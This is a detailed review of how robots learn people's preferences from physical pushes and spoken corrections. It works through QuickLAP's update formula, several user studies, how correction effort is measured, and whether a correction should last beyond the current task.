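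In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), twelve people used speech, gestures and touch to adjust shelves that came out of a robotic wall, while a hidden operator controlled the wall's responses. There was no fixed vocabulary, and people said things like "a little higher up" and "move all the way down". Some were frustrated that speech was less precise than touch, and one stopped using speech because they had to count how many steps the shelf should move.

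Others made speech more precise by naming a landmark, such as the second notch from the bottom, or by asking for one column to match another. One person who had started with gestures and touch later switched to short spoken commands for small changes in height. Some people gestured for a shelf to move and then signalled when it should stop, so they didn't have to describe the distance in advance. The operator decided how far "a little" should be, so the study shows which phrases people chose, but not how many centimetres they meant.

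Asking again works only if people can tell what changed. In BRIDGE's bathing task, a robot wiped participants' arms with a dry washcloth, and they could ask it to press harder or more softly. Participants also gave high success ratings to a version that ignored every request, and these ratings were not significantly different from BRIDGE's. Some said they had felt the changes they asked for. In a scratching task, where stickers marked the target on their arm, they rated the unresponsive version as a failure. A person correcting a cup's height can usually see whether "lower" had any effect, but someone correcting force may stop after one request while the robot's reward weight is still wrong.

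## What happened when pushes and speech were tested together?

A robot that receives a push and a spoken correction together could use the words to choose which weights to change and the push to help decide how much to change them. Abi Nader and colleagues built QuickLAP on this idea and compared it with learning from pushes alone, first with simulated people and then with real people.

### Two questions for a language model

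QuickLAP is designed for a person who pushes and speaks at about the same time. It sends the transcribed words to a language model twice, along with a list of the features and how much the push changed each one. The researchers used GPT-4o and gave it no extra training for the task.

In the first call, the model identifies which features the person's words are about. It returns a mask with a 1 for each relevant feature and a 0 for each of the others. Because features are coupled, a push can change an irrelevant feature a lot, so the instructions warn the model that a large change doesn't make a feature relevant. If someone presses the cup down and says "lower", the mask should be (1, 0, 0).

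In the second call, the model estimates how much each weight should change and gives its confidence in each change. "Stay away from cones" should lead to a large change in one weight with high confidence. "Stay away!", said near both a cone and a puddle, should lead to smaller changes in two weights with less confidence.

### The combined update

For each feature, the robot looks for the change in weight, δ, that makes

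δΔΦ − Λδ²/2 − (μ − δ)²/2σ²

as large as possible. The first two terms are the push likelihood and the prior, as in the push-only update. The third term is new. It treats the language model's suggestion μ as a noisy measurement of the gap between the person's weight and the robot's, and it penalises changes that differ from that suggestion. Setting the derivative to zero gives

change in θ = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

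| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ΔΦ | How much the correction changed the feature | The push |
| μ | The suggested change in the weight | The second call |
| σ² | How uncertain that suggestion is | The confidence score from the second call |
| Λ | How strongly the weight resists change | The mask from the first call |

The robot calculates σ² from the confidence score m as k²((1 − m)/m)², where k is a constant and a tiny extra term prevents division by zero. With k = 1, σ² is 16 at a confidence of 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and about 0.06 at 0.8. With the settings in Abi Nader and colleagues' appendix, Λ is about 1 for features in the mask and about a million for the rest, so the weights of features outside the mask barely change.

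The formula is a weighted average of ΔΦ/Λ, the change that the push would cause alone, and μ. The robot adopts μ when the language model is very confident (σ² is close to 0) and relies on the push when confidence is low (σ² is large). Because this is an average, a push and a phrase that both indicate a change of 0.5 produce a change of 0.5, not 1.

In the cup example, suppose the person makes the original push, with a feature difference of (0.5, 0.1, −0.3), and says "lower". The language model marks only lowness and suggests changes of (0.6, 0, 0), with σ² = 1 for all three features. Λ is 1 for lowness and 100 for the other two features, to keep the side effects visible.

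| Feature | Calculation | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowness | (0.5 + 0.6) / (1 + 1) | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Slowness | (0.1 + 0) / (100 + 1) | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Distance from laptop | (−0.3 + 0) / (100 + 1) | −0.003 | 0.30 |

The squared error falls from 0.36 to about 0.003, compared with 0.11 after the push alone, and the planner takes the low path. The mask removes almost all of the unintended learning.

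The example assumes that the language model suggests exactly the right value, 0.6. A suggestion of 0.2 would have raised the lowness weight to only 0.55, while a suggestion of 2 would have raised it to 1.45 and made the arm skim over the table. Much of the step size here comes from the language model rather than the engineer. The model's instructions specify a number between 0 and 6, and the push moves the result closer to the change that the person demonstrated.

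To keep learning stable, the researchers also limit how far words can move a weight. The limit is five times the feature change caused by the push. In the cup example, the limit is 2.5 for lowness and 0.5 for slowness. If the push didn't change a feature, the limit is zero, so someone who said "slower" while pushing the arm without changing its speed would teach the robot nothing about speed.

### Results with simulated people

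The first test used a simulated arm that carried a block past an obstacle to a target zone. Avoiding the obstacle often meant moving away from the target, so a correction that made the motion safer could also seem to show that the person cared less about reaching the target. The reward had seven features. The researchers paired the corrections with six short remarks, ranging from "Avoid the obstacle" to "AHH!", and compared four ways of learning from them:

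| Method | What changes the weights | Weight error (NMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | The push | 0.102 |
| Masked push | The push, for features in the mask | 0.100 |
| Language only | The language model's suggestion | 0.043 |
| QuickLAP | The push and the suggestion | 0.044 |

Adding language more than halved the error. But once the robot had the language model's suggestion, including the push in the formula made no measurable difference.

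The masked push used the words to select features, as QuickLAP does, but took the size of each change from the push. This barely reduced the error in the arm test, so QuickLAP's benefit came almost entirely from the suggested changes. Part of that benefit may just come from larger steps, because a suggestion can be up to five times as large as the change from the push, and the true weights in this test were as high as 25. Abi Nader and colleagues did not report a masked push with a larger step size, so their results can't show how much of the benefit came from well-chosen sizes and how much from moving the weights faster in the right direction.

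The second test used a simulated car with up to six features, including its speed, its position in the lane and its distance from cones, puddles and other cars. The simulated person cared a lot about avoiding cones and much less about avoiding puddles. In each of four road scenes, the person corrected the car four times when it came too close to a cone.

| Scene | Push only | Masked push | QuickLAP | Reduction from push only |
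|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

QuickLAP had the lowest error of these three methods in every scene. It also learned faster, with a lower average error after one correction than either push method had after four. The mask helped more here than in the arm test, accounting for nearly half of QuickLAP's average improvement over push only. The language-only version again performed about as well as QuickLAP, with an error of 0.20 in the four-lane scene.

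The simulated person always meant "avoid the cone" but used six phrases of varying clarity. QuickLAP's average error was 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 with "Be careful", still well below the 0.51 for pushes alone. The other four phrases gave errors between 0.19 and 0.21, and "Watch out for that thing" worked as well as "Stay away from construction zones". "Watch out for that thing" doesn't name an object, so the language model must have got the missing information from the list of feature changes caused by the correction.

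The physical corrections in the driving test were also unusually good because the researchers generated them by running the planner with the simulated person's true weights. The push-only robot's errors therefore came from how it interpreted good corrections, as with the perfect push in the cup example.

### Results with real people

Twelve expert users then tried the arm task. They corrected a simulated Franka arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller with a knob that moves in three dimensions, and explained each correction aloud. QuickLAP and the language-only version had similar errors, and both learned more accurate weights than the push-only version. Tests with simulated people had shown a similar pattern.

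In the main study, 15 non-experts used the driving simulator, which had a steering wheel, pedals and a microphone. The researchers chose driving because controlling a robot arm takes a long time to learn. Participants first watched the driving behaviour they were supposed to teach, then corrected the car, and finally watched what it had learned. Each person did this three times, with a different learning method and a different scene each time. The researchers balanced the order and the pairings across participants.

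| | Push only | Language only | QuickLAP | QuickLAP compared with push only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (NMSE) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 | p = 0.040 |
| Understandability | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 | p = 0.023 |
| Ease of use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 | Not significant |
| Predictability | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 | Not significant |
| Collaborativity | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 | p = 0.029 |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 | p = 0.022 |

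The four ratings are on seven-point scales, where higher is better. QuickLAP also had a lower error (p = 0.015) and a better average rank (p = 0.048) than the language-only version. Using the push in the update made a clear difference here, unlike in the simulations.

On understandability, people rated the language-only version much closer to QuickLAP than to the push-only version, but its error was almost the same as the push-only version's. A robot can apparently seem to understand someone without having learned their preferences much better, so anyone judging these methods by ratings alone would have overestimated how much the language-only version had learned.

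A simpler explanation for some of the low understandability ratings in the push-only condition may be that the car ignored everything participants said. They steered and spoke in all three conditions, because the researchers wanted everyone to give the same kind of feedback. If people knew they could only push a robot, they wouldn't be talking to it and getting no response.

Abi Nader and colleagues suggest that ease-of-use ratings were similar across methods because participants did the same things each time. The two ease-of-use questions were about whether the robot needed few corrections and whether the person had to keep correcting it, not whether steering was easier than speaking. QuickLAP's average rating was higher than those of the other methods but still below the midpoint of the scale.

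The advantage over pushes alone is encouraging, but it needs confirmation in a larger study because there were 15 participants and several p-values were just under 0.05. The result is also specific to a steering wheel. No one in either study touched a robot arm, so participants did not have to overcome an arm's resistance or control seven joints at once.

The car and the simulated arm also responded slowly to speech. For each intervention, recording the audio took about one second, transcribing it took one to two seconds, and each of the two language-model calls took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, for a total of about 3 to 6 seconds. In a 15-second arm motion, the robot would complete a fifth to two-fifths of the path before the words affected its weights. The push-only update has no such delay. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models and faster transcription could bring the delay below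 a second.

### How large was the improvement?

According to the paper's summary, QuickLAP reduces error by over 70% compared with both push-only learning and simpler ways of combining the two inputs. The full results support this figure only in the easier driving scenes. Compared with push only, the reduction was 70% with one cone and 87% with a cone and a puddle. Compared with the masked push, the simpler combination, the reduction exceeded 70% only in the scene with the cone and puddle, where it was 75%. QuickLAP's error in that scene varied so much between phrases that the standard error, 0.109, was larger than the average error, 0.076.

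The reductions elsewhere were smaller:

| Test | Push only | QuickLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulation, average of four scenes | 0.51 | 0.21 | 59% |
| Arm simulation | 0.102 | 0.044 | 56% |
| Non-experts, driving | 0.58 | 0.46 | 21% |

The last row is the best guide to what ordinary users might experience. The non-experts drove in three of the four simulated scenes. In those three, simulated people had an average error of 0.45 with push only and 0.21 with QuickLAP. Real people using QuickLAP ended with an error of 0.46, so they taught the car about as accurately as simulated people did with push only. This comparison is rough, because the real people may have made a different number of corrections, but it suggests that the simulations made the problem look much easier than it is.

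### Why "language only" did not test speech alone

The "language only" method is named for its final formula, which leaves out the push, but its language model still received a list of how much the push had changed each feature. When a simulated person said "Be careful" and steered away from a cone, the list showed that the distance from the cone had increased. The model's suggestion therefore depended on both kinds of correction, so the method's good results in simulation don't show that speech can replace pushing.

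The model also received information from the push through the second call's prompt, which lists the robot's weights after the push update. The formula, however, treats μ as a change from the weights before the correction. For the cup, the push update would raise the lowness weight from 0.2 to 0.7. A language model that followed the prompt literally might then output only the remaining increase of 0.1. The formula would average that with the push's increase and raise the weight to 0.5, although the person wanted 0.8. Abi Nader and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o made this mistake.

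A stricter version in the appendix, the "no-context" baseline, comes closer to testing speech without physical context. The language model received the person's words but neither the feature changes nor the robot's current weights. The baseline's error was considerably higher than QuickLAP's in both the arm and the driving simulations. Without the feature changes, the model could not reliably connect phrases such as "Careful!" or "Stay Away!" to a particular feature.

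This baseline shows that the physical context was valuable, but it is an imperfect test of speech alone. It removed both the robot's current weights and the feature changes, so the effects of the two removals can't be separated. The phrases were also ones someone might use to explain a correction they were already making. A person who could only speak would have more reason to say "move further from the cone", and the cup user would say "lower". Abi Nader and colleagues leave corrections by speech alone to future work.

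### Why indirect phrases caused trouble

In the simulations, every phrase referred, at least vaguely, to one of the robot's features. Non-experts often said what the car should do instead, such as "move to the right lane". Abi Nader and colleagues think this is why the language-only version did so much worse with non-experts.

The car's lane feature measured how well it stayed in the centre of whatever lane it was using, not which lane that was. If the language model matched the word "lane" to that feature and raised its weight, the car would be rewarded more for staying centred, but not for choosing the right-hand lane. To interpret the phrase correctly, the model has to infer why the person wants the right lane, which could be to avoid a cone, a puddle or another car, or to prepare for a turn.

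According to the researchers, QuickLAP performed better because the language model assigned lower confidence to such phrases, which gave the physical correction more influence. That explanation fits the formula and the results, but the researchers did not compare errors for direct and indirect phrases.

Low confidence can't fix every mistake, however. It increases the influence of the push only for features in the mask. Suppose the person presses the cup down and says "go under the lamp". The robot has no feature for the lamp, and the language model wrongly decides that the phrase is about staying away from objects. It marks only distance from the laptop and suggests raising that weight by 0.3. The push had reduced the distance by 0.3. With k = 1 and the same values of Λ as before (1 for the marked feature and 100 for the others), the result depends on the confidence score:

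| Confidence | σ² | Change in lowness weight | Change in laptop weight | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | Almost none | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Almost none | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | Almost none | +0.26 | 0.42 |

At low confidence, the robot correctly relies more on the push, but the mask has frozen the lowness weight. The robot therefore learns only from the push's side effect on the laptop distance, and the error rises above its starting value of 0.36. If the mask had included all three features, the update at low confidence would have been close to the ordinary push update, with an error of about 0.11. For an unclear phrase, a mask that is too wide is safer than one that leaves out the feature the person meant.

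The middle row also shows what can happen when words and movement conflict. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. A push-only robot would have learned that the person wanted to be closer, but QuickLAP balanced the two inputs and avoided that mistake. In another case, a participant's "cone" came out as "coin", and the language model recovered the meaning because the scene contained a cone and no coins. These are individual cases, and the researchers did not measure how often QuickLAP handled conflicting inputs correctly.

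The method depends on the language model's suggestions being right on average and on its confidence scores reflecting how likely each one is to be wrong. Abi Nader and colleagues assumed both, and they propose testing what happens when the scores are wrong. This test would be especially useful for indirect phrases, because the push has almost no influence when the model misreads a phrase with high confidence.

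### A comparison that separated the channels

In QuickLAP's study, everyone used both pushes and speech all the time. In *HINT-Blimp*, Koley, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to use pushes alone, speech alone and then a free mixture of the two. The robot was a small blimp, a helium balloon attached to a four-rotor drone. It had to work out which of eight places the person wanted it to go, so the study tested how well the robot identified goals and did not involve reward weights.

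The blimp keeps a large set of guesses, each combining a goal with a shape for the path to it. After a push, it compares its direction of movement over the next five seconds with the direction each guess predicts, and guesses that match become more probable. Like the directional method of Jin and colleagues, this ignores the size of the push. After a spoken direction, goals that lie that way from the blimp become more probable. Only a push provides evidence about the shape of the path, because "left" can describe where a goal is but not whether the route to it should curve.

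Five people each completed 20 trials with each method, for a total of 100 trials per method. A trial succeeded if the blimp reached the right goal within five pushes or commands. Speech alone succeeded in 63 trials and the mixture of pushes and speech in 86, with pushes alone in between. Almost half of the successful push-only trials needed just one push, but when the first push was ambiguous, the person had to walk over to the blimp to correct it. Most successful trials with the mixture took two steps. All five participants described pushing the blimp roughly the right way and then using a word to choose between the remaining goals. Four of the five preferred the mixture.

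Here the push supplied more information than the word, the reverse of the cup example, because the robot had to learn a place rather than a reward weight. A push can point almost directly at a place, while "left" covers a wide range of places. In the cup example, a push could not point directly at a reward weight, but "lower" named a single feature. The blimp also recognised only four directions, so from any one position a single word could identify at most four of the eight possible goals. People who could say "the goal by the window" might have done much better with speech alone.

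The study had only five participants, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people. Its design is still more informative about the two channels than QuickLAP's, because people in the speech condition actually relied on speech. None of these studies of combined corrections has used the same design on a robot arm that learns reward weights.

*Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation* (2025) also compared touch with speech and a joystick for steering a mobile robot while carrying water. Its five users rated touch better than both alternatives on five of six measures. Four found the speech recognition imperfect and said frequent commands could become tedious, especially for large turns. Continuous steering is a hard test for speech because the person has to keep talking, whereas someone correcting a reward weight hopes to say "lower" once and have the robot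 carry on by itself.

### What people chose when both were available

In *MOMO*, Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) let visitors to a trade fair correct a seven-joint industrial arm by pushing it, talking to it or using a screen. Visitors tended to push the arm for small spatial adjustments and talk to it for broader changes, such as "avoid the red box" or "move higher at the start". Many used the screen to compare the arm's path before and after a change.

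This pattern only loosely supports the division of labour in QuickLAP. Knauer and colleagues describe what they saw but don't report how many people chose each method or how well the corrections worked. Their system may also have encouraged the pattern, because a push added fixed points to a nearby part of the path, while a spoken request could trigger a ready-made function for avoiding an obstacle or changing speed. Neither kind of correction changed reward weights, so the arm could follow a corrected path without learning why the person wanted it.

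In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, 8 of the 12 people who adjusted the robotic shelves clearly preferred mixing speech, touch and gesture by the end. Sometimes they switched from one to another, such as by pointing at a shelf and then saying "move down". At other times they combined them in a single request, such as by saying "make a shelf here" while touching the wall to show where "here" was. The hidden operator interpreted these requests, so the study does not show how well a robot would understand them.

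## How much effort does each kind of correction cost?

A person who wants the cup carried lower can press on the arm for two seconds or say one word. Saying the word seems easier, but the person may have to repeat it after watching the arm finish its motion and seeing no difference. Which correction takes less effort therefore depends on what researchers count as effort and at what point they stop measuring it.

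### Force, time and questionnaires

An arm with torque sensors records a push as it happens. In their study of the one-feature rule, Losey and colleagues added up the size of the person's torque on every joint at every time step, and timed the contact separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, added up each joint's torque over the whole correction and then took the length of the vector of totals. If those totals keep the sign of the torque, pressing a joint one way for a second and then equally hard the other way for a second counts as no effort, whereas Losey and colleagues' measure counts both presses.

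The effort penalty in the model of the person differs again because it squares the force. Pushing with 2 units of force for one second gives the same total force as 1 unit for two seconds, but the harder push has twice the penalty. The model therefore predicts that people will favour long, gentle pushes, and a study that reports only total force can't check that prediction.

Speech involves no force, so comparing the effort of physical and spoken corrections requires measures that apply to both, such as the number of corrections and the time they take. Many researchers measure how demanding a task felt with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration.

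People also spend time watching the robot, which measures of force and contact time leave out. In Wang and colleagues' study, people waited an average of 13.5 to 14.8 seconds before correcting the arm when it moved directly or in an easily readable way. At that rate, each person would have spent about 15 minutes watching the 64 motions they supervised.

### One correction or the whole job

The total effort of getting a robot to behave well is the effort per correction times the number of corrections, plus the effort of watching the robot between them. A kind of correction that takes less effort each time can therefore take more effort overall if it requires more corrections or more watching.

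In the cup example, suppose a push takes the person 3 units of effort and a word takes 1. If "lower" raises the lowness weight by 0.3, one word puts the arm on the low path, for a total effort of 1. If it raises the weight by only 0.02, the planner doesn't switch until the fourth word, when the weight passes 0.275, and the total is 4. A push with the comparison step produces the low path immediately, for a total of 3. With the smaller increase, then, the words take more effort in total than the push, even though each word takes less. If the person also has to watch a 15-second motion after each word to see whether it worked, the four words take a minute.

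One push can also make another necessary. With the full update, the first push sends the arm skimming over the table, and a person who wants the low path has to push it back up, which brings the total to at least 6. Unintended learning therefore adds effort as well as reducing accuracy, as it did for the simulated person who had to undo the pull towards their own body.

### An arm that learns and an arm that only gives way

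In the first user study by Losey and colleagues, people pushed less when the arm learned from them, which shows how much of the effort of pushing comes from repetition. The ten participants were between 18 and 34 and had technical backgrounds, but none had used the arm before. They attempted each task twice with the learning arm and twice with one using only impedance control. The researchers asked them to produce the target motion with as little interaction as possible.

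The reductions in total force and contact time were both significant (p < 0.0001). Participants also rated the learning arm better on effort, at 5.10 compared with 1.25 on a seven-point scale where higher means less effort. This rating comes from two questions about whether the robot needed much correction, similar to QuickLAP's ease-of-use questions. They measure how often people felt they had to step in more than how tiring each push was.

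The statistics for force and time probably overstate how certain the results are. Ten people each made two attempts at each of three tasks with each of two kinds of arm, and the reported tests appear to treat nearly all 120 attempts as independent. The researchers avoided this problem with the ratings by analysing them person by person, and those results are just as clear.

Some of the difference was inevitable, because an arm that always returns to the wrong path has to be held away from it. The comparison therefore measures the effort people spend when a robot ignores their pushes, and doesn't show that pushing is an easy way to teach. Participants also didn't rate the learning arm as significantly more predictable on either of the two questions about this. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes made the arm seem to "fall into another mode". People who can't anticipate the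 effect of a push have to watch what happens before deciding whether to push again.

### Does a harder push give a better correction?

The effort penalty assumes that people trade off making a more exact correction against doing less work. Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off with 60 people. As in the study of correction timing, a robot arm put shapes into matching holes, but here the colours had to match too. Each person watched 64 attempts and could guide the arm by hand whenever they thought it necessary. Across all 3,840 attempts, they made over 1,950 corrections.

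The researchers varied how good the robot was and how its arm moved, which gave six conditions with ten people in each. Without help, the good robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials and the poor one in 25%. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half missed the holes altogether. The arm took either a short, efficient path, an exaggerated path that made its goal obvious early on, or a misleading path that first headed towards other holes. Again, the robot only appeared to learn. Participants expected a bonus for its successes, but everyone received the full amount.

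Wang and colleagues scored precision by how close the gripper's position and rotation were to the correct ones at the end of the first correction. In every condition, corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, but the correlation was weak. For the poor robot, the correlation was weaker when its motions were exaggerated than when they were efficient (p = 0.0075).

This somewhat supports the effort penalty, which was used earlier to explain why a push can stop short of what the person wants. But the correlation is weak, so effort is a poor guide to the precision of any single push. Differences between people could also produce the correlation, if careful people both hold on longer and finish closer to the target. The analysis treated each correction as independent, although many came from the same person, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their statistics.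 There is therefore little evidence here that a robot should trust hard pushes much more than gentle ones.

### When people don't correct the robot

Some learning methods treat a lack of correction as approval. The study is a good test of this assumption because the researchers knew which trials would have failed.

People missed 11.3% of the corrections the poor robot needed, but only 2.8% of those the good robot needed (p < 0.0001). They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the trials where the good robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the poor robot (p = 0.017). Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people would trust the good robot too much and the poor one too little. They suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. The timing of corrections fits this explanation, because with efficient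 or exaggerated motions, people stepped in when the good robot had about 15% of its path left but waited until the poor one had less than 5% left.

Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, even though the poorly performing robot needed three times as many corrections, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

To see how far a robot can trust silence, we can apply these rates to one person's 64 trials:

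| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that would fail | 48 | 16 |
| Failures left uncorrected | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Trials that would succeed | 16 | 48 |
| Successes left uncorrected | 15.7 | 43.3 |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were failures | 26% | 1% |

If the robots took silence as approval, the poor robot would be wrong about a quarter of the time and the good robot about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues report different values for the last row, 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, and they advise against trusting silence when a robot is highly competent. Those values are hard to reconcile with their own miss rates and mix of trials, which imply the opposite pattern. Silence is least reliable when the robot is still bad at the task and has the most to learn.

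Wang and colleagues consider a missed correction more harmful than an unnecessary one, because an unnecessary correction still ends at the right hole. That makes sense for a robot learning where to put a shape, but it makes less sense for one learning reward weights, because an unnecessary push can make those weights less accurate.

A wrong hole is also an obvious mistake. With a preference such as the height of a cup, people may notice the problem and decide that it isn't worth fixing. Suppose that, in units of reward, the effort of pushing is 0.1 and the effort of saying a word is 0.02, and that people think only about the current motion. The high arc loses them 0.21, so they would correct it either way. The skim over the table loses only 0.03, so someone who could only push would let it pass, but someone who could speak would say "higher". If nobody corrects the robot, any remaining fault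 therefore loses them less than the effort of correcting it, so we learn more about the robot from a lack of correction when correcting is easy.

### The hidden costs of speaking

Saying "lower" takes almost no physical effort, but the person first has to work out what is wrong and find a word that the robot will connect to the right feature. They then wait for the robot to recognize and interpret the word, which took QuickLAP about 3 to 6 seconds. If they see no change, they have to decide whether the robot misheard, misunderstood or made too small a change, because repeating the word helps only in the first and last cases.

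Suppose each spoken "lower" takes 5 seconds, including the wait, and the robot gets it right four times in five. If the robot ignores the word the rest of the time, the person needs 1.25 attempts on average, or about 6 seconds. If it instead makes an equal change in the wrong direction, the person also has to undo the mistakes, and the average rises to 1.67 attempts, or about 8 seconds. Both figures assume that errors are random; if the robot has no feature for what the person means, repeating the word will never work.

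Few of the studies of language corrections measure this effort. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the robot's learned reward changed after each correction, but participants typed, so nobody had to wait for speech recognition or repeat a misheard word. Yang and colleagues' participants also typed, and they saved time compared with choosing between two motions.

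### Language against guiding the arm by hand

*Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct comparison. A seven-joint arm acting as a bartender carried a wine bottle dangerously close to a tower of crystal glasses, and people had to make its path safer. They could give a language command, guide the arm by hand, draw a new path or program the robot's obstacle avoidance with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers conducted ten interviews.

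| | Average tries | Success | Average time | Ease of use | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.33 | 100% | 81 s | 92 | 72 |
| Guiding by hand | 1.78 | 56% | 139 s | 88 | 96 |
| Drawing | 1.89 | 65% | 120 s | 74 | 88 |
| Programming | 4.00 | 92% | 284 s | 58 | 48 |

Language took less time than guiding the arm by hand, both overall and per try (roughly 61 seconds compared with 78). Guiding often failed because people showed the arm a path that its joints couldn't follow. People still found guiding almost as easy as language and much more predictable, since they controlled the final path directly.

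The result supports using language for a correction like "stay further from the glasses". It is less informative about pushes as evidence for reward weights, because the system edited one path and learned no reward. A robot that learns from a push needs only a brief nudge, not a complete path that it can follow exactly. Bucker and colleagues also don't specify whether people spoke or typed their commands, so the 81 seconds may not include speech recognition.

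Other studies compare physical guidance with interfaces that don't use speech. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach an arm three tasks by physically guiding it, using a joystick or making hand gestures in the air. Guiding was the fastest method for every task. Showing the arm how to wrap a cable took 24 seconds by guiding, compared with 65 by joystick and 75 by gesture. On a seven-point scale, people rated the mental demand of guiding at 1.71 and that of the joystick at 3.86. The joystick had the lowest physical demand, but everyone chose guiding as the easiest method.

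*DexDirect* (2026) found the same trade-off between mental and physical demand. Moving an arm by hand instead of using one remote-control system reduced mental demand from 3.19 to 1.77 and raised physical demand from 2.72 to 3.23. Overall workload fell, which suggests that guiding a well-balanced arm by hand can be worth the physical effort.

The arm and the task matter, though. Gleeson, Currie and colleagues compared tapping and pushing a robot with pressing buttons. Buttons did slightly better with a small, compliant desktop robot and a simple scripted task, while physical commands did better with a stiffer, human-sized arm and a more complex task. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (Maric, Zoric and colleagues, 2024), 24 people demonstrated a simple drawing. Using a virtual marker was about eight times faster than guiding the arm and involved half the workload,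 which suggests that moving a robot's arm is hard work compared with moving one's own.

No study appears to compare the workload of speaking and pushing while a robot learns reward weights. Abi Nader and colleagues come closest, but their participants steered and spoke in every condition, so the ratings can't separate the effort of each. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares the workload of a different pair of reward-learning methods. Twelve people answered questions about which of two motions they preferred, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by guiding it through the motion. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for guiding, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

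### What people do when they can avoid the effort

Besides using questionnaires to ask people about effort, researchers can record which kinds of feedback people use when they have a choice, as Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) did in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*. Their 33 participants taught a robot arm to putt a golf ball into a hole. After each of 40 pairs of swings, everyone used on-screen buttons to mark which swings they liked. Fifteen people had only this option. The other 18 could also mark a swing as an example to follow or avoid, change the speed, change how much the robot experimented, save a swing and return to it later, or guide the arm through a swing by hand.

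The group with more options taught the robot better. Its robot hit the hole a median of 26.5 times in 80 swings, compared with 5 for the other group (p = 0.0013). The first success also came sooner, after an average of 17.6 swings instead of 34.6, although the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups had to sit through all 80 swings, so the number of swings before the first success is the better guide to how much work it took to make progress.

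A quarter of the people who could demonstrate the task by guiding the robot's arm opened that option, but most of them stopped before moving the robot, and only two completed a demonstration. Beierling and colleagues suggest that the physical effort put people off, and that people may also have found the robot intimidating or not seen what a demonstration would add. The results don't show which of these reasons mattered. According to the researchers, a strategy that included demonstrations could teach the task in fewer than 20 swings, so people who avoided the effort may have missed a faster way to teach it.

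Nearly all participants used the speed control, and they rated it among the easiest to use. Like the spoken correction "slower", it changes one property in a given direction. But participants moved a slider instead of speaking, and guiding the arm through a complete swing is more work than a brief push. The study shows that people may leave a physical option unused when a button is within reach, so it isn't safe to assume that a robot will receive plenty of pushes.

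### People who can't push the arm

Vanc and colleagues point out that guiding a robot arm requires safe access to it, a control mode that lets it yield and enough physical ability to move it. Someone who is in another room or whose arms are paralysed therefore can't push the cup robot. For them, the effort of a push is effectively unlimited, so even a slow and unreliable speech system is an improvement.

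*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) presents a system that lets people with paralysis tell an assistive robot their preferences by speech or text. In a test, participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences through a questionnaire, by choosing between pairs of options, and by commenting in their own words. Commenting took about two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants rated it less mentally and physically demanding and felt that they had performed better. Average effort and frustration were also lower for commenting when one person's ratings, which had raised both averages, were excluded.

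## Is a correction meant for this once or for good?

A person who says "lower" to the cup robot may want cups carried lower only while a cupboard door above the table is open. Even if the robot gets the direction and size of the change right, it can still undo the change too soon or keep it too long.

### Four readings of one correction

Suppose the robot has four cups to carry this evening and four more tomorrow. The person corrects it while it is carrying the first one. An engineer can build in any of four readings of that correction:

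| Reading | Rest of the first cup's path | Other cups this evening | Tomorrow's cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield and return to the plan | High | High | High |
| Change this motion only | Low | High | High |
| Change the rest of the task | Low | Low | High |
| Change later tasks too | Low | Low | Low |

Yielding is enough when someone bumps the arm by accident. Changing one motion is enough when someone corrects the robot because a cupboard door is open, unless the door stays open all evening. Someone who dislikes high arcs wants the change to apply tomorrow as well.

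The engineer also decides where a task ends. In the table, the whole evening is one task. If each cup were a separate task, a change to the rest of the task would affect only the current motion.

### What existing systems assume

Robots that treat pushes as disturbances return to their plan when the person lets go. Losey and colleagues' robot instead changes how it does the rest of the task. Their model holds the person's reward weights constant during a task but allows them to differ between tasks.

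The update starts each task from an initial estimate of the weights, but the formula doesn't specify where that estimate comes from. A single setting can therefore determine whether a correction lasts beyond the current task. It lasts only for that task if engineers reset the estimate to the original weights, but carries over to later tasks if they start from the weights the robot has just learned.

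A robot can also change later motions without changing the present one. Losey and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work in which a person corrects the robot during one attempt and it improves on the next. In the cup example, such a robot would keep the first cup high and the other seven low.

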